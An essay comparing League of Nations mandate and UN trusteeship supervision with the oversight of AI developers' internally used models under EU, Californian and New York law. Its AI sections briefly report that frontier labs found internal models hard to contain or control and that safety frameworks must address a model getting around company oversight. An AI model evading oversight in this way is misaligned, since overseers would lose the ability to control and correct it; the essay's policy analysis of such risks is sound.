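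Britain, France, Belgium, Australia and New Zealand placed their African and Pacific mandates under the UN's new trusteeship system. South Africa refused to do the same with South West Africa. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly declined to approve South Africa's plan to annex the territory. South Africa promised in 1947 to keep sending reports, but announced in 1949 that it would send no more.

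South Africa's government came to argue that its mandate for South West Africa had lapsed with the League. Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) dates this argument to 1946. But in October of that year the South African legation in Washington described the country's responsibility as "necessarily inalienable", and in a letter of July 1947 South Africa promised to govern in the spirit of the existing mandate. It probably changed its position as it became clear that the UN would not agree to annexation.

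### The court rulings of 1950, 1966 and 1971

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the successor to the League's Permanent Court, for its opinion, which the court gave in *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950). South Africa relied on a comparison with private law, in which a mandate can end when whoever granted it no longer exists. The court rejected the comparison because the League had only supervised South Africa and had never been its principal in the private-law sense, and because the purpose of the mandate was to benefit the territory's inhabitants and humanity in general.

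The court also pointed out that South Africa had authority over the territory only through the mandate. If the mandate had lapsed, as South Africa argued, its right to govern had lapsed too, and it could not keep that right while refusing the obligations that came with it.

The duty to report was harder to uphold, because the Council that received the reports was gone and nobody had expressly transferred its work to the UN. The judges acknowledged this doubt but reasoned that the sacred trust required supervision under the Covenant, that the need for it remained, and that the UN had a body doing similar work. They also cited South Africa's statements of 1946 and 1947 as evidence that it had accepted continuing obligations.

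In *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950), the International Court of Justice held unanimously that South West Africa was still under mandate. By twelve votes to two, it held that South Africa still had to submit reports and forward petitions, with the UN as supervisor. But it decided by eight votes to six that South Africa had no legal duty to place the territory under trusteeship. The opinion was advisory, and South Africa did not accept UN supervision.

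Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa on 4 November 1960 to get a binding judgment. They relied on the clause in the mandate that let any League member take a dispute to the court. South Africa objected that the court had no jurisdiction, but the judges rejected the objection in 1962. They heard oral arguments and testimony from March to November 1965.

On 18 July 1966 the court rejected the claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken the mandate. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case. According to the International Court of Justice's case overview, *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*, the two countries had not established any legal right or interest in the matter. The prevailing judges thought that a single state could sue to protect particular interests of its own, such as its missionaries'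 rights, but that only the League's own bodies could hold South Africa to account for how it treated the inhabitants. Those bodies had closed twenty years earlier.

A statement published by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, protested that the court seemed to have settled this point in 1962. The objection is reasonable, because the court had little reason to accept jurisdiction and spend years on evidence if the two countries had no standing to complain. Greece had been able to sue Britain over Palestine in the 1920s because a Greek citizen's contracts were at stake. Under the 1966 ruling, a foreign businessman was better protected than the people the mandate was meant to benefit.

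The General Assembly ended the mandate that October. Quimbee's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia*, a summary for law students, explains that the Assembly found South Africa had breached the mandate by imposing apartheid. South Africa ignored the decision, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the International Court of Justice concluded by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. South Africa stayed for almost nineteen more years, until Namibia became independent in March 1990.

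### The supervised party's advantage

Britain proposed ending the League's supervision of its mandate in Iraq, supplied most of the evidence that Iraq was ready for independence, and opposed having a League representative there who could have checked the result. South Africa stopped reporting, and the UN had to prove that South Africa was still obliged to. Japan had also decided for itself when to stop reporting, which it did several years after leaving the League.

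The 1950 opinion suggests a better starting point, that obligations last as long as the power they came with. South Africa's refusal to comply shows that this principle needs enforcement. But the opinion did leave South Africa without a legal defence, and for the next forty years it governed the territory without a claim that other states accepted.

The League also had the advantage of a list of the fourteen territories and the government responsible for each, while AI regulators have no such list of the models that companies use internally.

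### Which laws reach models inside a company

Kwon and Casper point out that AI models used only by a company's staff often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs.

The line between research and deployment is also hard to draw. A model that helps write its successor's code is doing useful work while also being part of the successor's development. Staff may gradually come to rely on it without anyone deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison of the laws also covers a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

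| | Does it reach internal use? | What officials get | Does it identify who is covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, in most cases | Mainly the company's safety framework, and reports of serious incidents | Providers must notify the European Commission of models above a computing threshold |
| California (SB 53) | Yes, for the largest developers | A confidential risk summary every three months, and incident reports | No registration |
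| New York (RAISE Act) | Yes, for the largest developers working in the state | Much the same as California | The largest developers must register |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | It would cover the developer, but could block only outside release | Code, training data and model weights, on request | No registration |

The EU's AI Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use. It regulates general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, but a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational internal use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that this exemption would cover a company using AI to speed up its commercial work.

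They still expect regulators to see little of these models, because the Code of Practice requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should arguably require the detailed report too. Companies have a reason to prefer the narrower reading, and no court has settled the question.

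California's and New York's laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that never releases a model does not have to publish a report on it. But the largest developers' safety frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These developers must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so for now each company decides whether its use qualifies.

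### Needing information to get information

Kwon and Casper identified a circular problem in deciding whether a law applies. Officials may need to know how much computing power the company used for training, what the model can do, and how staff use it, but they often have no right to demand these facts until they have shown that the law applies.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only when officials asked. The main penalty would be a ban on releasing the model outside the company, which would not deter a company with no plans to release it. Such a company could break the law for years without officials noticing, unless an employee told them.

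Unknown models are a more serious problem for regulators than unknown companies. Very few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, and most are well known, so a regulator could list them in a few minutes. An unknown developer is possible but would have to hide enormous spending on computing. It is much harder to learn that one of the well-known companies has a new model that only its researchers use.

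New York's registration rule mainly solves the easier problem of identifying which companies to supervise. The largest developers must file a statement with the state's new office before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York, and renew it every two years. This gives officials a list of companies, and a developer could not plausibly claim later that it did not know the law applied. But officials cannot tell from the statement which models a company uses internally.

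A register of models would help more. The EU has the beginnings of one, because providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when the computing power used to train a model passes a set threshold. However, the AI Act defines providers as companies that place models on the market, so a company that intends to keep its model internal could argue that the duty does not apply to it.

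Officials could also collect information about developers' computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters as well as powerful models, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity companies also know roughly how much computing a developer has. Their records cannot show what a model does, but a regulator could use them to decide when to ask the developer.

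Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to decide when an internal model should come under supervision. Rules could depend on what the model does, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure. This matches the risk well, but officials would have to trust the company's description. Rules could instead apply once the total computing power spent on running the model passes a threshold. This would be easier to verify and harder to evade, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Using both would be sensible, with the computing threshold as a backstop for companies that understate what their models do.

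Models also change after a company has assessed them. A company could test a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. Each change might look too small to report, but together they could make the model much more capable. A rule that applies only on release would miss these changes. Regular deadlines, like those for the League's annual reports and California's quarterly summaries, help catch them.

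### Keeping the strongest models internal

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

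There is a good case for holding a dangerous model back, because criminals cannot use it through a public product and the company has more time to fix its faults. But the company could still use the model to write code, run experiments and build the next model, with fewer safeguards than a public version would have. It would also avoid publishing the report that California and New York require on release. Outside researchers, who find many of a public model's faults, could not test it.

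Regulators would still receive the quarterly summaries and any incident reports. Embedded evaluators might see the model itself, though OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing what it finds about such models.

OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If Anthropic is right, a company that withholds a model because of its dangers should have to tell the regulator and explain why, and the model should be supervised more closely. Under current American laws, withholding the model mostly reduces what the company must disclose.

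## What the United Nations changed after 1945

The UN Charter of 1945 kept the League's principle that a government ruling someone else's territory should answer to an international body, but changed most of the procedure. Eleven territories came under the new trusteeship system between 1946 and 1950. Ten were former mandates, and the eleventh was Somaliland, which Italy had lost in the war. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under the system.

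A new body, the Trusteeship Council, took over supervision. In *Mandatory Statehood in the Making*, the closing chapter of her history *The Guardians*, Pedersen (2015) writes that American intervention forced this second attempt at international oversight. She also describes how Ralph Bunche, an American scholar and diplomat, helped develop it.

| | The Commission | The Trusteeship Council |
|---|---|---|
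| Members | Experts sitting for their personal competence | Delegates of governments |
| Balance | Most members came from states without mandates | Equal numbers of states with and without trust territories |
| Inhabitants' petitions | Went through the mandatory power | Could go straight to the UN |
| Hearing petitioners | The League's Council refused it | The Council's rules allowed it |
| Visits | None | Regular, at times agreed with the government |
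| Stated aim | Well-being and development | The same, plus self-government or independence |

### A council of governments

The drawback of the new membership was that each delegate took instructions from home, so New Zealand, which ruled Western Samoa, voted on its own performance there. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of Annual Reports* (1950) lists the members' comments on one of New Zealand's reports. Britain, whose own reports would come before the same delegates, commended New Zealand for faithfully fulfilling all its obligations. The Philippines wanted future reports to include more about the law-making powers that New Zealand had kept, and Iraq wanted it to introduce universal suffrage. Orts, the Belgian member of the old Commission, had often been one of its sharpest questioners even though his country held a mandate, and he had not needed his foreign ministry's approval.

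States without trust territories gained half the seats on the Trusteeship Council. The Council decided by majority vote, so no single government could veto a criticism. But a tied vote defeated a proposal, so the governments with territories could still block one if they all voted together. The Soviet Union had a right to a seat but left it empty until 1948, in protest at the terms of the first trusteeship agreements.

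In December 1947 the Trusteeship Council heard Sylvanus Olympio, who spoke for the Ewe, a people split between the Gold Coast, British Togoland and French Togoland. Such hearings did not turn the supervisor into a court, as the mandatory powers had feared in 1926 they would. Olympio did not get the Ewe reunited, but he could answer questions and meet delegates from other countries, and in 1960 he led French Togoland to independence.

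### The Samoan petition of 1946

The Council's first serious test came from Western Samoa, whose complaints the League had dismissed in 1928. In October 1946 New Zealand submitted a draft trusteeship agreement for the islands to the UN. Two days later its Administrator showed the terms to Samoan leaders, who objected that they should have seen them earlier. He then called a fono, or assembly, of representatives from every district. They discussed the draft for four days with no New Zealand officials present and gave him a petition on 18 November.

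More than a hundred leaders had signed the petition. They asked for self-government, with New Zealand as "Protector and Adviser" on the model of Britain's relationship with Tonga. They also wanted to discuss the division of the Samoan islands, whose eastern part belonged to the United States.

New Zealand forwarded the petition in January 1947. In April its delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, asked the Council to express no view until its representatives had inquired in Samoa. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Twenty-First Meeting* (1947) records his conditions. He wanted experts in colonial administration who would stay long enough, because, he said, too many visitors had come to Samoa for a week or two and then written a book. He also insisted that the mission should only find facts and that New Zealand was not giving up any of its responsibility.

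Awni Khalidy spoke for Iraq, which had been under mandate until 1932. He supported the visit, but said that his part of the world felt "a horror of commissions of inquiry", having seen people put some of their conclusions to political use and ignore the rest. The UN Trusteeship Council agreed to the mission unanimously. Two days later it received an estimate of $50,000 for two months, which may help explain why such visits could not be frequent.

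New Zealand's Labour government, which had made peace with the Mau in 1936, wanted this inquiry. The mission is therefore good evidence of what a visit can find out, but not of whether an unwilling government would have allowed one.

### Eight weeks in Samoa

The mission had three members. Francis Sayre, an American, was the Council's president. Pierre Ryckmans had been governor-general of the Belgian Congo, and Eduardo Cruz-Coke was a Chilean senator who took the place intended for Khalidy. Felix Keesing, an anthropologist from Stanford University, advised them. Their secretary was P. M. Anker, formerly of the League's Mandates Section.

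The United Nations (1947) report describes how its mission to Samoa worked. The members spent several days in Wellington, where they met the prime minister, Peter Fraser, and questioned officials and scholars who knew the islands. They were in Samoa from 4 July to 28 August, apart from a short trip to Tonga to see the system that the petitioners had cited. For about ten days they toured the outlying districts by car, boat and canoe and on foot. They held public meetings in the main villages and also saw people privately, because some of the evidence was confidential.

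Nearly everyone supported the petition in public. Speakers wore the old uniform of the Mau and told the mission that their leaders had the right to settle the details. But many Europeans and some Samoans told the members privately that a large part of the population, perhaps a majority, wanted self-government but not yet. They feared that rivalry between the leading families would turn into open conflict.

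The three members could not agree on how many people held this view. Several of the Samoan witnesses who expressed it worked with the administration or had become British subjects, which weakened their testimony. However, they knew more than most about running a government. Some members attributed the public unanimity to Samoan custom, under which people who lose an argument in a fono do not voice dissent when its leaders announce the decision. Witnesses also alleged pressure from high-ranking leaders. The members did agree that the opposition, whatever its size, was politically negligible and concerned only the timing.

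### What the visit revealed

The three representatives of the district of Falealili had signed the petition, but when the mission visited in July, they joined other local leaders in asking for a period of education before self-government. The members would not have learned this by reading the petition in Geneva or New York.

The members also found that the petition, which reads as a rejection of trusteeship, rested on a misunderstanding. The leaders had thought they were choosing between independence and indefinite foreign rule. They had not understood that the draft agreement, unlike the mandate, expressly promised progress towards self-government. The mission met no hostility to the UN, and Samoan leaders even proposed that the UN settle disputes over New Zealand's vetoes.

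The petition did not mention racial discrimination, which the members judged to be the deepest grievance. Witnesses said Europeans got better pay, promotion and treatment in hospitals. According to the report, the main theme of many complaints was "The whites behave as masters and treat us as an inferior race." The law classed residents as "Samoan" or "European", although about 93 per cent of the "Europeans" had Samoan ancestors. Under its technical rules, the child of a Samoan father might not qualify as European, while the child of a Chinese father did.

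Outsiders also discovered the village councils, which kept order and dealt with hygiene and school attendance almost entirely outside the official structure. The central administration mostly ignored them, so readers of its annual reports were unlikely to learn how well Samoans already governed themselves.

The visit also helped the members reject some complaints. Officials had removed English from primary schools for more than a year, and many Samoans believed the aim was to delay their political progress. The mission concluded that the reasons were purely educational. It traced other grievances to rumour, which spread easily because there were few sources of public information.

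Visits introduce their own biases. Two New Zealand officials travelled with the mission and were in Apia, available for consultation, for most of its stay. The members praised their hosts warmly and wrote that New Zealand had never thought of exploiting the islands for profit. They noted that some witnesses' criticisms went "as far back" as the 1918 influenza epidemic, but did not explain that it had killed about a fifth of the population after New Zealand's military administration failed to quarantine a ship.

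### What New Zealand did

The mission concluded that Samoans could not yet run a modern state without help, but that they could learn only by holding real responsibility. It recommended:

- a Government of Western Samoa, led by a New Zealand high commissioner and the three highest-ranking chiefs;
- a legislature with an absolute Samoan majority;
- a local public service commission;
- legal recognition of village government.

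New Zealand would keep control of defence, foreign relations, currency and the constitution, and the high commissioner could veto laws. This was much less self-government than Samoan leaders had proposed. They wanted a parliament of 41 Samoans and three or four Europeans, with a right of appeal to the UN against any New Zealand veto. The European residents had asked for a ten-year transition.

Under the formal procedure, Samoans would have waited until the end of 1948 for an answer, because the UN mission's report had to go through the Trusteeship Council and then the General Assembly. They were also reluctant to accept an offer from New Zealand before they knew what the UN would recommend. The mission's members therefore told both sides informally how their thinking was developing. On 27 August, while the mission was still in Apia, New Zealand announced plans that closely matched the members'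 own.

New Zealand's parliament passed the law on 25 November 1947. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Eleventh Meeting* (1947) shows that the Council was still debating the mission's report on 8 December, with George Laking, an official who had accompanied the mission, representing New Zealand. The visit and the private talks therefore mattered more than anything the Council later resolved.

The new legislature had fourteen Samoan members, five members elected by the European community, and six officials. The mission had proposed letting it only discuss the budget and make recommendations, but New Zealand gave it control of finance. In 1950 the American delegate told the Council that the law contained most of the mission's substantial recommendations, but that it was too early to judge the results.

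New Zealand had been considering reforms before the mission arrived, but the mission probably made them faster, more generous and easier for Samoans to trust. In 1961 a United Nations commissioner supervised a vote on the territory's future, open to all adults, and a large majority chose independence. Western Samoa became independent on 1 January 1962, but for nearly three decades afterwards only title-holders could vote for most seats in its parliament. The mission had worried in 1947 that self-government might strengthen title-holders' control over everyone else.

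### Supervision or decolonisation?

Elsewhere, the effect of supervision is harder to separate from the general collapse of empire. France's two African trust territories, Togoland and Cameroon, became independent in 1960, but so did twelve French colonies in Africa that no UN mission had supervised. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, only a year or two before neighbouring Uganda and Kenya.

Events in Tanganyika also moved faster than the supervisors expected. In 1954 a visiting mission suggested that the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain objected to any timetable, and the United States disowned the idea even though an American had helped to write it. Julius Nyerere, the leader of the main nationalist party, went to New York in 1955 to argue for a timetable before the Council. The hearing gave him publicity abroad and standing at home. Tanganyika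 became independent less than seven years later, far sooner than the mission had suggested.

The Cold War limited supervision of the territories that great powers cared about most. The United States took over Japan's former Pacific islands on special terms that placed them under the Security Council, where it had a veto, and let it close areas for security reasons. It tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958. After fallout from a 1954 test injured islanders, they petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council expressed regret and urged precautions if the tests continued, but it did not stop them, and testing went on. The islanders could petition the UN directly, so their complaint reached New York without delay, but the Council's members could not or would not stop an American weapons programme.

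Pedersen argues that the League's practices unintentionally undermined the imperial order, so supervision may have helped cause the decolonisation that later overtook it. Historians can learn from archives how officials and petitioners used the League, but not how long an empire would have lasted without supervision. A statistical comparison would not settle the question either, because there were only eleven trust territories and each differed from its neighbours in many other ways. Visits and hearings probably improved the terms and timing of change where a government was already willing, as in Samoa, and achieved much less where it was not.

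### Reporting on human rights

The Trusteeship Council suspended its work in 1994, after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent. Governments still send reports to international supervisors under the UN's nine core human-rights treaties. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) lists the League Covenant and the UN Charter among the early agreements that required such reports.

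The committees that review governments' reports under UN human rights treaties are closer to the Permanent Mandates Commission than to the Trusteeship Council, because their members are independent experts. They read a government's report along with "shadow reports" from campaign groups, question a delegation in public, and publish conclusions that they cannot enforce. Unlike the Commission, they can receive evidence from a government's critics without it passing through that government first.

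When governments negotiated the convention against racial discrimination in 1965, several, including France, thought reporting would be meaningless unless individuals could also petition. The final convention required every member state to report on its own conduct but let each one decide whether to allow individual petitions.

### How much the reports achieve

*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) compared the quality of states' reports under the Convention against Torture with how widespread torture was, and found that the reporting process was associated with less torture. Simmons and Creamer describe the study as the first systematic test of self-reporting's effect on human-rights outcomes. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary of their 2018 article, also describes positive changes in domestic policy. Many researchers, however, have doubted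 that any of this changes behaviour. Simmons and Creamer cite Oona Hathaway and Emilie Hafner-Burton among those who argue that human-rights treaties have achieved little because enforcement is weak.

In *The Proof Is in the Process*, they look for what could produce such results and document four mechanisms across treaties, countries and years:

- officials who repeatedly have to defend their country's record may come to accept the standards behind the questions;
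- governments learn to collect information and build the capacity to act on it;
- campaigners, journalists and members of parliament use the reports and the committees' conclusions to press for change at home;
- the committees' work helps to develop the law.

The third needs people who can put pressure on their own government, which most inhabitants of the mandates could not do.

Researchers usually measure torture by scoring yearly accounts from Amnesty International and the US State Department on a short scale. They report the effect as a change in that score, or in the chance of a better one, which nobody can reliably convert into a number of prisoners spared.

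It is harder to show that reporting caused the gains. A government that is already reforming has more reason to report promptly and fully, so good reports may result from improvement instead of causing it. Creamer and Simmons found in earlier work that reports to the torture committee had improved over time, but that finding covers only the states that submitted reports. Statistical methods can reduce this problem but not remove it, so it is safer to say that reporting is "associated with" the gains, as their abstract does, than that it produced them.

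The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that monitors now look harder for abuses and classify more acts as violations than they did decades ago, so a country whose human-rights score stays level may have improved. After correcting for this, he found a positive relationship between joining human-rights treaties and respecting them. Some of the early pessimism about the treaties may have come from monitors' changing standards.

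The committees also depend on the governments they supervise, which elect their members and decide their budget. Some of these governments submit their reports years late. *The Influence of Politics on the Work of the UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (Zyberi and Salama, 2023) describes political disputes over state reports, individual complaints and the committees' interpretations of the treaties. The UN has undertaken four major initiatives to strengthen the system since 1988 and was still reviewing it when the paper was written.

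## Why supervision failed, and how far AI developers are comparable

People argued about whether the mandates system changed anything before they argued about human-rights reports. Pedersen's lecture *Eine heilige Aufgabe der Zivilisation* (2006) traces how opinion swung. Rappard, the first head of the Mandates Section, thought the system opened a new epoch in colonial history. By 1937 George Padmore, a leader of the pan-African movement, was calling it a huge swindle that let the great powers enlarge their empires without appearing to annex anything. According to 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Colonial Administration (Africa)*, scholars of the 1960s and 1970s also stressed how much of the old empires survived in the system. Historians still disagree, partly because they measure success differently.

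### Restraint, empire and publicity

Michael Callahan, who has written two books on the B mandates in Africa, thinks the system restrained colonial rule. In Pedersen's summary, he argues that it created new norms that were progressive and humane. She gives an example that supports his case, although it comes from New Guinea, a C mandate. After the Anti-Slavery Society campaigned against planters flogging their labourers there, the Australian government, afraid of bad publicity, abolished flogging over the protests of its own officials in the territory. It also prosecuted an adventurer who had told a meeting of anthropologists in London that shooting a few people would break any resistance to labour recruiters.

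Callahan's books leave out South West Africa and Syria, where the mandatory powers showed much less restraint. Forji Amin (2026), a harsher critic, partly agrees with Callahan. *From Colonizers to Guardians* finds the African mandates almost indistinguishable from colonies in practice, but accepts that the threat of international embarrassment sometimes curbed the worst abuses.

In *International Institutions and the Colonial Origins of Law and Development*, the legal scholar Antony Anghie (2016) argues that the supervision itself did harm. International law did not then cover the internal affairs of European states, but in the mandates an international body could ask about everything from wages to tribal customs. Its members used the answers to work out standards of good administration. Because they understood "well-being and development" mainly in economic terms, they came to see the inhabitants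 largely as labour that governments should protect and make more productive.

Anghie's main example is Ruanda-Urundi. Belgium charged the territory for the loans that built its infrastructure. When members of the Commission asked in 1935 whether the debt was too large, the Belgian representative answered that the territory's minerals would pay for it. Output of gold and tin ore had doubled in a year. But more mining required more workers, so the administration had to loosen the chiefs' traditional claims on people's labour. Anghie concludes that mandated peoples could gain formal sovereignty while outsiders kept control of their economies. He sees the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as the Commission's successors.

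Anghie also writes that the system furthered international justice "in extremely significant ways" and helped Namibia and Nauru to become independent. He has strong evidence of what the Commission's members wanted to know and why, but weaker evidence of what effects their questions had, because colonial governments also built mines and railways with local labour in places the League never supervised.

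Pedersen disagrees with both men because both assume that governments ran their mandates differently from their colonies. She finds that governments usually kept to their established national practices. Japan ruled its islands much as it ruled Korea and Taiwan, and South Africa brought its pass laws and reserves to South West Africa. Sir Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, professed loyalty to the mandate before the Commission in 1927, but admitted in his memoirs that he had paid it little attention and had organised the territory as he had learned to do under Lugard in Nigeria. Lugard was by then a member of the Commission, which regularly congratulated Britain on Tanganyika.

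In her view, the system mainly changed how governments talked. They had to publicly justify ruling other people, and the Commission could give legitimacy to those that accepted its principles or take it away. By 1939 the few people who followed the subject closely regarded South Africa as a kind of rogue state. In Palestine, years of public criticism from every side weakened Britain's wish to stay. She therefore does not call the system a failure, according to Finck's notes on their interview.

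The historian Udi Greenberg, who reviewed her book in *A World Made Safe for Empire*, was less sure that the change of language mattered if officials in the territories carried on as before. He thinks Iraq is the rare case in which the Commission clearly shaped a policy, since Britain needed international approval to end the mandate. To get it, Britain agreed to share Iraq's oil with Germany and Italy and to accept protections for minorities, but nobody enforced the protections, so only the concession to other European powers had any effect.

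Pedersen's account fits the cases best, but it describes how supervision affected reputations. Article 22 promised the inhabitants well-being and development, and by that measure supervision mostly failed.

### Did mandates do better than colonies?

The obvious test of mandate supervision is to compare a mandate with an ordinary colony under the same government. Ralph Bunche, who later worked on trusteeship at the United Nations, did this in his 1934 Harvard doctoral thesis, which compared French rule in Togoland, a mandate, with French rule in neighbouring Dahomey, a colony (Robinson, *Ralph Bunche and African Studies*). The thesis examined how colonised people fared under each arrangement (Foreign Service Journal, 2020), and Bunche appears to have found little practical difference.

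The comparison was well designed, because both territories were in the same region and had the same ruling power. But it covered only one pair of territories after little more than a decade of supervision, and Togoland had also spent thirty years under German rule. There does not seem to be a broader statistical study comparing the mandates with similar colonies. Economists have used the borders dividing Cameroon and Togoland to compare British with French rule, but both sides of those borders were under mandate, so these studies cannot measure what the League's supervision added.

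Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that a comparative method would not work for the system as a whole, because the territories differ in too many ways. After ten years of research, she concluded that governments did not generally run mandates differently or better than colonies. In her lecture she compared Tanganyika with Kenya, where settlers had seized much of the land. Tanganyika avoided this mainly because the Colonial Office was tired of Kenya's settlers, though Britain's wish to have a model mandate to show the League probably helped.

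Britain also made it difficult to compare mandates with ordinary colonies by attaching some mandates to neighbouring colonies. Forji Amin describes how it joined the British Cameroons to Nigeria and British Togoland to the Gold Coast, largely to save money. This is itself evidence that mandate status changed little. However, a comparison could also miss a real effect if supervision improved colonies and mandates alike. Pedersen read the League's records alongside the Colonial Office's and found that Britain introduced legislation on child slavery in Hong Kong, an ordinary colony, partly to fend off interference from Geneva.

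### Supervision and cooperation

The Commission's members believed they had to help governments as well as supervise them. They thought the two duties belonged together, because a government that expected advice would be more open than one that expected blame. This sometimes worked. Ormsby-Gore told the members about the quarrel between missions in Tanganyika and the recruiting of soldiers in the British Cameroons before anyone had complained.

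The policy also partly reflected the Commission's weak position, because a government that took offence could tell the members less. But cooperation worked poorly with a government that was hiding something. Pedersen thinks the Commission went easy on Japan over its fortifications in return for Japan's continued reports and visits to Geneva after it left the League. If so, the members avoided hard questions to keep getting information they had reason to doubt.

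In a crisis, cooperation could mean taking the government's side against the inhabitants. At the Rome session of 1926, the French member of the Commission played down the Syrian revolt as a local affair among the Druze, and argued that shelling Damascus had probably cost fewer lives than sending in troops would have. Pedersen describes how Rappard, Lugard and Van Rees reacted angrily and suggested that France had mishandled the whole mandate. But they then set about restoring France's authority. The Commission refused to receive the Syrians who had travelled to Rome to testify, and wrote in its report that further resistance would only delay independence.

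Publicity might have offset this closeness to governments, but it also declined. After Germany left the League, the Assembly stopped discussing the Commission's reports each year, leaving only the Council to review them. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that in these last years supervision ran "on autopilot", though the Commission's criticism of Britain over Palestine still caused a public dispute.

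### What the members took for granted

Almost none of the members questioned whether a government should rule, though they could be severe about how it did so. In an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation, Greenberg notes that even Anna Bugge-Wicksell, who came from a country without colonies, believed Europeans had a "civilizing mission". Pedersen named Palacios as the exception in that interview, and possibly Ormsby-Gore, who served only briefly. Palacios expected "agitators" to become ordinary politicians once they held office.

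Pedersen thinks racial assumptions explain why the other commissioners blamed agitators for the unrest in Western Samoa. The territory had representative institutions, a working economy and almost universal literacy, and she sees the Mau as much like the national movements of the Baltic states or the Balkans. Lugard also had a fixed prejudice against people of mixed descent, which probably hurt Olaf Nelson, the half-Samoan merchant he refused to meet.

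The members' "deep textualism" also held them back, according to Gallagher, who draws on Pedersen's book. They were good at catching a government that claimed sovereignty in a decree, as Belgium did when it tried to bring Ruanda-Urundi under its Congo administration, but they gave much less weight to information about what was happening in the territories.

### Three explanations

A supervisor can fail because it does not know what is happening, because it knows but cannot act, or because it does not want to act. Reviewers of Pedersen's book have found signs of all three. The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face* lists ignorance and bad faith, but also "genuine idealism and diplomatic skill".

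One way to tell whether the members lacked power or will is to look at what they did when acting was easy. They could always write a harsh sentence in a report or listen to a petitioner in private. If they criticised an abuse and nothing changed, they lacked power. If they had reason to doubt a government and still did neither, they probably lacked will.

A famine in Rwanda, described in Gallagher's summary of Pedersen's findings, shows how the explanations can overlap. It began in the east in 1928, and Belgium responded so slowly that the Commission took notice. Under this pressure the administration provided food aid. It also had chiefs force people to grow food crops, which the Commission's Belgian member defended as a local tradition. The other members accepted his explanation. By the time the famine ended in 1930, about 40,000 people had died and 100,000 had fled, and the members congratulated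 themselves on having made a colonial power act.

The Commission's members did not ask who was doing the forced labour. Nearly all the chiefs were Tutsi and the labourers were Hutu, an arrangement that Belgium had largely created. Pedersen also found that the administration built many roads in the region during the famine, which suggests that starving people had to work on them for food. The members knew about the famine and had enough influence to get food sent. They also knew about the forced labour and approved of it, though they may not have known about the roads.

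| Case | Did not know | Could not act | Did not want to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondelzwarts, 1922–23 | Partly: never saw the inquiry's evidence | Mainly: the censured Administrator kept his post | Little sign |
| Syria, 1925–26 | At first | Partly | Partly: wanted French authority restored |
| Western Samoa, 1928 | Partly | Little sign | Mainly: refused to hear Nelson and condemned him |
| Bahá'í houses, 1928–33 | No | Mainly: Iraq ignored the Council's request | No |
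| Rwanda famine, 1928–30 | Partly: perhaps unaware of the road work | Little sign | Mainly: accepted forced labour |
| Assyrians in Iraq, 1931–33 | Little: foresaw the danger | Mainly: Britain opposed a League representative | Partly: did not insist on one |
| Japan's islands, 1930s | Mainly | Partly | Possibly: avoided hard questions |
| Palestine white paper, 1939 | No | Mainly: Britain went ahead | No |

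Japan's islands are the only famous case in which supervision failed mainly because of ignorance. The famous cases probably understate the importance of ignorance, because an abuse that nobody in Geneva heard of could not become famous. Pedersen chose her material partly by looking for issues that had caused trouble in Geneva. She also notes that New Guinea was so far away that much of what happened there never reached the Commission.

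Lack of power explains half the cases, but the Commission usually lacked power because a more powerful body did not want to act. The Council could have demanded more of governments, but the states on it that held mandates preferred not to. Lack of will therefore contributed more to the failures than the table suggests.

Fear of governments does not explain well why members of the Permanent Mandates Commission sometimes lacked the will to act. They attacked British policy in Palestine in 1930 and again in 1939. In the 1930s, according to Pedersen, they even urged Britain to put down Arab opposition more forcefully than it wanted to. They were most reluctant to help people who wanted to govern themselves, as the Samoans and many Syrians did. Better information would have changed little in those cases, because the petitioners had already made their wishes clear.

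### How developers differ from mandatory powers

The largest legal difference is that AI developers are not sovereign. Britain and France helped decide what the Council asked of them, and no court could fine them. Developers have no vote on the laws that bind them, and officials in Europe and the United States can already demand their documents. A regulator that knows about a problem is therefore more likely than the League to be able to act on it.

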